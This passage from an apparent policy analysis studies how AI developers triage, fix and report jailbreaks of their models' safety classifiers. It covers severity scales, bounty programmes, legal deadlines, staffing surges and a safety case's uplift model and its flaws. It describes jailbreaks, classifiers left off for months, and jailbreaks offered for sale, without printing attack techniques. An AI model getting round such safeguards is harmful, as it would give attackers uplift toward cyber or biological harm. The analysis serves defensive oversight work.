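If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated "Informational" (CJS-0). Otherwise, staff add the four scores to get a provisional level. The levels above zero are Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff can raise the provisional level but not lower it.

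Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after staff confirm the severity. Time spent arguing about the level would therefore not count towards its response time. Anthropic has not published deadlines for the lower levels.

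The scale would not have settled the argument over Amazon's report. Anthropic said other models could do the same work, which would make the capability gain zero and the jailbreak CJS-0. Officials who believed the jailbreak unlocked the full abilities of Mythos would have given it the highest score for capability gain. But both sides would have known to test the claim by giving the same tasks to other models, then using the jailbreak to try harder ones.

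Two of Anthropic's three reasons for raising a level affect the queue in ways that a manager should plan for. One is that several open jailbreaks may be worse in combination. The single team in the earlier examples averaged 4 open reports when reports arrived singly and 12 when they arrived in batches of five. Four reports form 6 pairs and twelve form 66, so clustering greatly increases the number of combinations someone may have to check.

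Another reason is the lack of a quick fix. This is sensible from the point of view of risk, but it moves the slowest jobs to the front. If one team starts a six-week repair before five two-day repairs, all five wait at least six weeks. A developer should therefore give long repairs to separate staff, or put a temporary block in place and return to the quick ones. (The third reason is that a single output may be dangerous enough to justify a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.)

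A jailbreak's level can also jump while its report waits for the lab's response. A trusted finder's secret technique scores zero for discoverability but gets the full score once it is public. If a frustrated finder publishes five jailbreaks they have already reported, all five reports may become more urgent that day without any new ones arriving.

CNAS proposed a different set of axes. One of them, "depth", has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. Depth separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that keep working through a long conversation or a long autonomous task. The AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, worked much better on single questions than on long tasks.

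The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, so a manager can't use it to decide whether the next free engineer should work on a cyber jailbreak rated High or a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

### Where outsiders can send a jailbreak

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that run jailbreak bounties, set very different conditions for different kinds of report. In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

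| Developer and subject | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Paid bounty, by application | Confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid programme, open to anyone | Finders may publish after agreeing the timing, and may tell other affected developers |
| OpenAI, weapons | Paid bounty, by application | Confidentiality agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback forms in its products | No promise of action |
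| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme | – |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Email address for problems with its models | – |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure rather than to the danger of the subject, because the government's intervention over cyber skills gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it had a credible way to receive reports. They would like the company to open a similar route for reports about weapons.

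Payment also affects when reports arrive. In 2025 Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks related to weapons, with more for those that worked on more questions and gave better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour from the top reward. But paying more for better jailbreaks also gives someone with a partial one a reason to keep working on it before telling the company. An unpaid programme lacks that incentive, though it may attract fewer experts and, because anyone can submit, more weak reports.

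Developers use paid monitors as well as volunteers to find jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets. It also keeps customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days, a requirement that it says reduces customers' goodwill but lets staff investigate jailbreaks. A jailbreak reported much later could be harder to reproduce if the relevant conversations have been deleted.

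Developers are more likely to listen to a well-connected finder, but they still may not fix the problem. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. The two have often had to contact people on the right team personally, which most finders can't do.

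### Sharing between developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an agreement to share information. Outsiders don't know how much the members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to disclose this. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't tell much about the labs' capacity to respond from the fact that the agreement exists.

When members share only a warning about a jailbreak, every recipient has another report to reproduce and rate. Including attack examples and harmless requests for training a classifier could save each recipient days of work, though each developer would still have to train and test its own fix.

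Members can also use the Forum to pass on warnings that a bounty participant might be unable to send to a second company because of a confidentiality agreement.

Labs can also share information through governments. Anthropic has promised to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks, give them new safeguards to test, and take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June executive order. Anthropic (2026) also reported in September that it had shared intelligence from its misuse investigations with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". None of these arrangements sets a public deadline for warning another developer.

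### Legal deadlines for reporting

California and the European Union both require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets deadlines for these reports. The EU's AI Act requires them "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days.

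| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first notice |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
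| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines apply to reporting an incident rather than fixing it. The EU code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. The code therefore allows for incidents that last months.

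Most jailbreak reports probably trigger none of the deadlines. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm, certain cases of stolen or altered weights, and certain losses of control or acts of deception by a model. The EU's categories also generally apply only after something serious has happened. Amazon's report described a weakness that researchers had found in a test, and there is no public evidence that an attacker used it. Even if a 15-day deadline had applied, Anthropic could have met it without fixing the jailbreak.

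California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, and the European Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model. But neither law sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak. US government officials chose the 90-minute deadline they gave Anthropic, so other developers had no rule to plan for.

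### Borrowed staff when several areas need help

Staff transfers like those before Fable 5's launch help much less when a surge hits several risk areas at once, because each area may need the same people.

Suppose a developer has one team for cyber jailbreaks and another for biology. Each team receives 0.4 reports a day and can fix 0.5, and borrowed engineers can fix another 0.5 a day in total. If ten extra reports arrive for one team, it clears them in about 17 days with all the borrowed engineers. If both teams receive ten extra reports and share the borrowed engineers equally, they need about 29 days. If the engineers can't be borrowed because their own teams are busy, the cyber and biology teams each need 100 days.

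Even a shared reserve is valuable, but a developer can't promise a 17-day recovery in both areas at once. These figures also depend on borrowed engineers working at full speed from the first day and being able to help with the slowest step.

A reserve can also already be in use when a surge begins. Anthropic had already doubled its safeguards team when it had to deal with the suspension three days after Fable 5's launch. Any further help would have had to come from teams that had just given up staff or from new transfers who knew less about the system.

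Anthropic also had other work to do on its safeguards. At launch, a manager there told Fortune (2026) that they might block some harmless requests at first and that the company was working on improvements. The new cyber classifier then added false positives during routine coding. In biology, the main improvement was an update on 7 August, 59 days after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in tests, the update cut by about 85% the number of requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model. Anthropic hasn't said whether the cyber work delayed the biology update, or whether the same people did both.

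When several developers have trouble at once, they can't easily borrow engineers from one another, because a competitor's engineers have no access to the model and would need time to learn its safeguards. Developers also depend on some of the same government officials. In June 2026, officials were negotiating over Fable 5 while vetting OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.6. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for selected partners, and OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. There is no public evidence that one case delayed the other, but if two more models had launched in the same fortnight, developers who had finished their fixes could have had to wait for official testers.

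A developer that runs out of specialists can reduce the danger while it waits. Anthropic can widen what it calls the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and send those requests to a weaker model. Changing a threshold takes far less work than building a precise fix, so a small team could do it for several risk areas in a day or two. A wider margin wouldn't stop a universal jailbreak that hides the request from the classifier completely, and the team would have to narrow the margin later. Fable 5 users waited two months for Anthropic to narrow it for biology questions.

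## What a safety case can claim about response time

A developer that widens its safety margin or borrows engineers is trying to keep the danger low while it works on a fix. Outsiders may want evidence that these measures are enough. A safety case is meant to provide it through a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues wrote a detailed example for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. In their example, the developer has a one-month grace period to correct a deployment after risk begins to rise.

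### The premises and their evidence

The main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold. Risk here means expected harm, such as expected deaths per year. The claim rests on five premises.

| Premise | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known pathway | Expert judgement of capability tests |
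| Evaluations give a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead | Results from paid attackers, a model of misuse, and expert judgement |
| That bound is below the threshold | Said to follow from the definition of the threshold |
| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month | The developer's policy of doing so |
| The safeguards stay in place | The developer's commitments, and the absence of outsiders likely to remove them |

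The evidence for the one-month correction is the weakest because it is a policy, which shows only what the developer intends. Clymer and colleagues describe at length how to hire and motivate the people who attack the safeguards, including making sure they own no shares in the company. The paper contains little about the people who repair the safeguards, though a footnote recommends practice drills.

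The argument also defines the start of the month in two different ways. In the outline, the month starts when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold. In the full version, it starts when the developer sees risk above the threshold, which would permit a month of excessive risk. The outline's version is probably the intended one, since the accompanying policy requires the developer to act when an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold.

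### How the uplift model works

The second premise depends on what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. It covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. In any scenario, the risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral is therefore the average chance of success.

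Experts estimate a, D, f and the chance of success without AI. Capability tests help them estimate the chance of success with an unguarded assistant and Q, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day. The paid attackers provide the last input, E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

Safeguards reduce risk in this model by slowing people down:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

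Suppose a novice makes three requests a day. With an unguarded assistant, 90 requests take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards. Many people will have given up before day 90.

The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The paper's second equation is meant to give the risk with no assistant, but it contains the success probability for an unguarded assistant. This must be a slip, because the paper defines the correct term just above and never uses it.

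The slip would matter to anyone who copied the formula. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, which succeed on average 0.1% of the time without AI, 0.15% with the guarded assistant and 2% with the unguarded one. The guarded assistant adds 0.005 successful attacks a year, but the printed equation gives −0.185, as if the assistant prevented attacks. Since safeguards never make an attack easier in this model, the printed equation can never give a positive number, and every guarded assistant would pass.

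Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Three are that each attempt lasts at least two weeks, that attempts are independent, and that a fixed number occur each year, spread evenly. The other three are that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that they gain little from exceeding a fixed number of requests per day.

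### Three months to the threshold

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. Attempts start at random times spread evenly over the deployment. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster, unguarded pace. The researchers average many runs to see how risk changes over time.

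With their example inputs, risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. They conclude that a one-month grace period is short enough. (Their printed pseudo-code seems to count the progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the real code does the same, it overstates the risk, which is an error on the safe side.)

Neither figure describes a real developer. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, a placeholder for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. The three-month figure depends on their example inputs, and a more capable assistant could shorten it even if the response team stayed the same.

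The two periods also start at different times. The three months run from the day the jailbreak appears, while the promised one month runs from the day the developer recognises the danger. A developer that needs the whole month therefore has only two months to recognise the danger.

### When attempts cluster around a jailbreak

The threshold limits expected harm, and the expected number of successful attacks is the sum of each attempt's chance of success, whether or not the attempts are independent. The assumption of independence therefore matters less than it seems to. If all ten of a year's attempts took place in March, the expected number of successes would be the same as if they were spread over the year, provided the safeguards were no weaker in March.

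Clustering does matter if the attempts come when the safeguards are down. Suppose the safeguards fail for a tenth of the year, and attempts made then have a 2% chance of success instead of 0.15%. If the ten attempts are spread evenly, one falls in that period and the expected number of successes is 0.034. If half of them fall in that period, the expected number is 0.108, more than three times as high.

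Clymer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a released jailbreak changes neither the rate nor the spacing of attempts. That assumption is hard to believe for a jailbreak that many people hear about at once, because its release could prompt both attempts and further discoveries. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports offers of jailbreaks for two Claude models on a Telegram channel, though none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Such an offer doesn't prove that the jailbreak works, but a working one could reach many buyers in the same week.

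Additional attempts would also shorten the three months. As a rough guide, suppose risk rises steadily and reaches the threshold after 90 days. If the jailbreak attracts enough people to double each day's increase, risk reaches the threshold after 45 days. A developer that needs 30 days to respond would then have 15 days to notice the jailbreak instead of 60.

### When breaches and repairs cluster

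The simulation includes only one breach. Adding more universal jailbreaks on the same day wouldn't change its result, because one is enough to remove the safeguards completely. But a series of jailbreaks over time could matter a great deal. Suppose a new one appears every 45 days and the developer fixes each in exactly 30 days, as promised. Someone who works on an attack for 165 days could still have 120 days of unguarded access. In the simulation, the risk crossed the threshold after about 90 days of continuous access. The two cases aren't equivalent, because people may lose time between jailbreaks, but a limit on how long each repair takes doesn't limit the total time without safeguards.

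The one-month promise also does not account for other work. The hypothetical developer adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. Daily updates could work well for a burst of familiar jailbreaks if software can label them, but they leave no time for people to reproduce an unfamiliar one, argue about its severity or choose harmless examples for the new filter.

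For the single team in the earlier example, batches of five raised the share of reports that took longer than 30 days from 5% to 37%. A developer that tested its response with isolated reports could therefore promise in good faith to respond within a month, then miss that deadline for more than a third of reports when they arrive in batches.

However, the safety case requires the developer to deal within a month only with reports that threaten to push risk above the threshold. If a fifth of reports are severe and the team always works on them first, only about 0.4% of severe reports take longer than 30 days, even when severe reports arrive five at a time. If half of all reports are severe, the share is about 3%. Triage therefore does the most to make the promise credible, provided that staff recognise severe reports quickly.

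Triage doesn't help if the repair is slow. Anthropic estimates that some fixes can take months, and one of those could exceed the promised response time even with nothing else in the queue.

### Withdrawing the model instead

Clymer and colleagues have a good reply to most of these problems. Their simulation already assumes that the safeguards fail completely and never recover, so a backlog couldn't leave the assistant less protected than they assume. The developer can also restrict access to the assistant instead of fixing the jailbreak within a month. Restricting access doesn't require a classifier, a training run or an available engineer, so a long queue of repairs shouldn't prevent it.

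Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours, but under a government order, so the episode is little evidence of when a developer would choose to withdraw a model. Withdrawal is so costly that developers will want to be sure it is necessary. If severe jailbreaks arrive in bursts, they may also face the decision several times in a few months. Three withdrawals of 20 days each would take the model offline for about a sixth of the year.

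Withdrawal also requires someone to judge that the danger is serious enough, and during a surge, reports may be waiting for that judgement. The backstop therefore depends partly on response capacity, unless the developer restricts access automatically when nobody has rated a report in time.

Late detection is a more serious problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block biological weapons requests did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the records of what they would have flagged.

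This was a configuration error rather than a jailbreak, but it contradicts two premises of the example safety case. The safeguards did not stay in place, even though no outsider had removed them, and the developer could not respond to a danger it hadn't noticed. Anthropic later had Claude search the stored conversations, and staff read the ones it flagged and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about the consequences, but the time it took to notice the error is still a concern.

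A second failure on the same platforms shows that repair can take up very little of the time a system is exposed. Contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web, which is less than half a percent of the two weeks. A developer that reported only its time from discovery to containment would have an excellent record despite the long exposure.

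Evaluations have the same problem. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office writes that an incident during an April 2026 evaluation went undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The whole margin in the simulation is also three months. Withdrawing a model after that long would stop it from helping further, but people would keep what they had already learned.

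Finally, some harms may take days rather than months. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow for such threats and leave them to future work. Anthropic's case for its biological safeguards also assumes that a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. But thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that one exchange might be enough if it removed the only obstacle stopping an attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concedes that the company is less confident in its safeguards if short exchanges can help that much.

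Cyber attacks are probably the clearest case of a faster threat. If an attack takes less than two days to build, as in Epoch AI's tests, even a developer that restricts access a week after learning of a jailbreak could be too late to prevent the attack. For threats this fast, a safety case can't rely on the response, so it has to show that jailbreaks are rare and hard to use.

### What developers have claimed

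No developer appears to have published a response-time claim that accounts for a surge of reports. Anthropic has come closest. Its policy for models that need stronger safeguards requires the company to show that it will identify and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" that they don't meaningfully help an attacker cause a catastrophe, but doesn't specify a number of days.

Anthropic also made a forecast in May 2025. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or fewer. This is partly a claim about response time, because availability depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If they appear independently at rate λ and each lasts W days, the share of days with at least one available is

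1 − e^(−λW)

| Time each jailbreak stays available | Average gap between new ones, for one day in ten | Average gap, for one day in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 95 days | 45 days |
| 30 days | 285 days | 134 days |

If fixes take three times as long, the forecast holds only if new jailbreaks are a third as frequent.

The forecast also doesn't cover how the days are distributed, which matters more than the total on Anthropic's own view of the threat. One day in ten is about 36 days a year, and the forecast would be met whether those days were scattered or consecutive. A novice who needs weeks of continuous help would get little from scattered days, but would get five weeks of help if the days formed a single stretch because several jailbreaks arrived together and the team fell behind.

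The February report repeated the forecast and offered as evidence that Anthropic had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak for these safeguards since May 2025. Nine months without one doesn't rule out an average of one every three months, because a Poisson process with that average has a 5% chance of producing none in that time. At that rate, a jailbreak would be available on about 10% of days if each took ten days to fix, and on about 28% if each took 30 days. The record therefore supports the forecast only if jailbreaks are fixed quickly.

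Anthropic wrote that jailbreaks testers had found privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", but didn't say how long. It promised to improve and to cover the subject again in its next report. It had also given less priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks, because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. That may have been a sensible use of staff, but it removed one way of noticing a jailbreak that nobody reports.

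The next report came out in August, and thezvi writes that its discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier reports. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and The Next Web describe its incidents in detail but give no repair times for jailbreaks. rud.is also points out that cyber attacks are not one of the report's four main threats and have no risk rating or threshold of their own. A developer can't show that its response time is short enough if it hasn't said how much risk is too much.

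The contractor failure is also hard to reconcile with the forecast. In both earlier reports, Anthropic said it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down and harmful requests were answered as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available. It expected such periods to be rare. On the contractor platforms, the classifiers were off for eleven months. The comparison isn't exact, because the forecast concerned the public, not contractors, but a claim about availability should say which users it covers.

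The Next Web wrote in August that no other developer had published anything comparable to Anthropic's report on its safeguards.

### A claim that allows for surges

A developer could replace the one-month promise with a claim that outsiders can test. The figures below are for the single team in the earlier examples, which fixes one report every two days on average. A real developer would need to use its own figures.

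| Part of the claim | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Start and end | Time runs from the first message to anyone at the company until a fix has passed testing and reached every affected product |
| Speed during a surge | If six severe jailbreaks that need separate fixes arrive on one day, while another incident takes up half the team for two weeks, there is at least a 95% chance of fixing all six within 30 days |
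| Total exposure | Universal jailbreaks are available for no more than 60 days in any 180 |
| Restricting access | Access is restricted if nobody has rated a report after three days, or if a severe jailbreak remains unfixed after 20 |
| Reopening the case | The developer reviews the whole argument after a more capable model, a larger surge or a missed limit |

The surge should be based on a dated event, as in the earlier stress scenarios. The choice of percentile matters as much as the surge. Suppose the team sets aside all other reports and no further severe reports arrive. With half its capacity for two weeks and all of it afterwards, it would complete an average of 11.5 fixes in 30 days. If the surge contained ten reports, there would still be a 29% chance that the last fix would take longer than 30 days. With six reports, that chance would fall to about 3%.

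The limit on total exposure needs its own simulation, with several breaches instead of one and more attempts after each jailbreak becomes public. The 60-day limit in the table is a placeholder. If the simulated risk crosses the threshold at 40 days, the developer has to fix jailbreaks faster, restrict access sooner or make attacks harder.

Drills can provide evidence about the response team. A tester could send several new jailbreaks through the ordinary reporting channel on a Friday evening, without warning, while the team has its usual backlog. The set should include some jailbreaks that share a weakness, some that don't, and at least one that a new classifier alone would not fix. Clymer and colleagues already suggest giving variants of one jailbreak to many testers to measure how well automatic patching works. Sending unrelated jailbreaks together would also test the people who respond.

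A developer can't run enough drills to prove a claim about a high percentile of response time directly. It would need 59 independent surges without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 95% of the time. At that confidence level, six successful drills would rule out only a failure rate above 39%. Drills are more useful for measuring how long each step takes. The developer can put these times into a queueing simulation and compare them with the latencies of real reports. Drills should also include jailbreaks that nobody reports, to measure how long the developer takes to notice them.

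The rule for restricting access has to account for the time before the report arrived. If there is evidence in the logs that people had been using a jailbreak for two months, another 20 days may be too long. If an early fix is unlikely, the developer should restrict access immediately, because waiting would achieve nothing. Anthropic has not tied the levels of its draft severity scale to such restrictions.

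The limits also shouldn't be so strict that the developer learns to ignore them. In the example with triage and batches of five, about 3% of severe reports would still be open after 20 days, or roughly one a year. A team could start with a milder measure, such as widening the safety margin or turning off the risky feature, and withdraw the model only if tests showed the jailbreak still worked. Someone who isn't responsible for sales should have the authority to decide.

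Developers should review the safety case when they have a new model, even if nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, whereas the example safety case covers only novices with little money. Well-resourced attackers may work faster and find their own jailbreaks, so developers would need to reassess both the three-month margin and the list of pathways.

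The review should also reassess past risk. After finding the contractor failure, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also concluded that similar problems were more likely to exist. A developer that finds one long-undetected gap should therefore assume longer detection times everywhere else until it has checked for similar gaps there.
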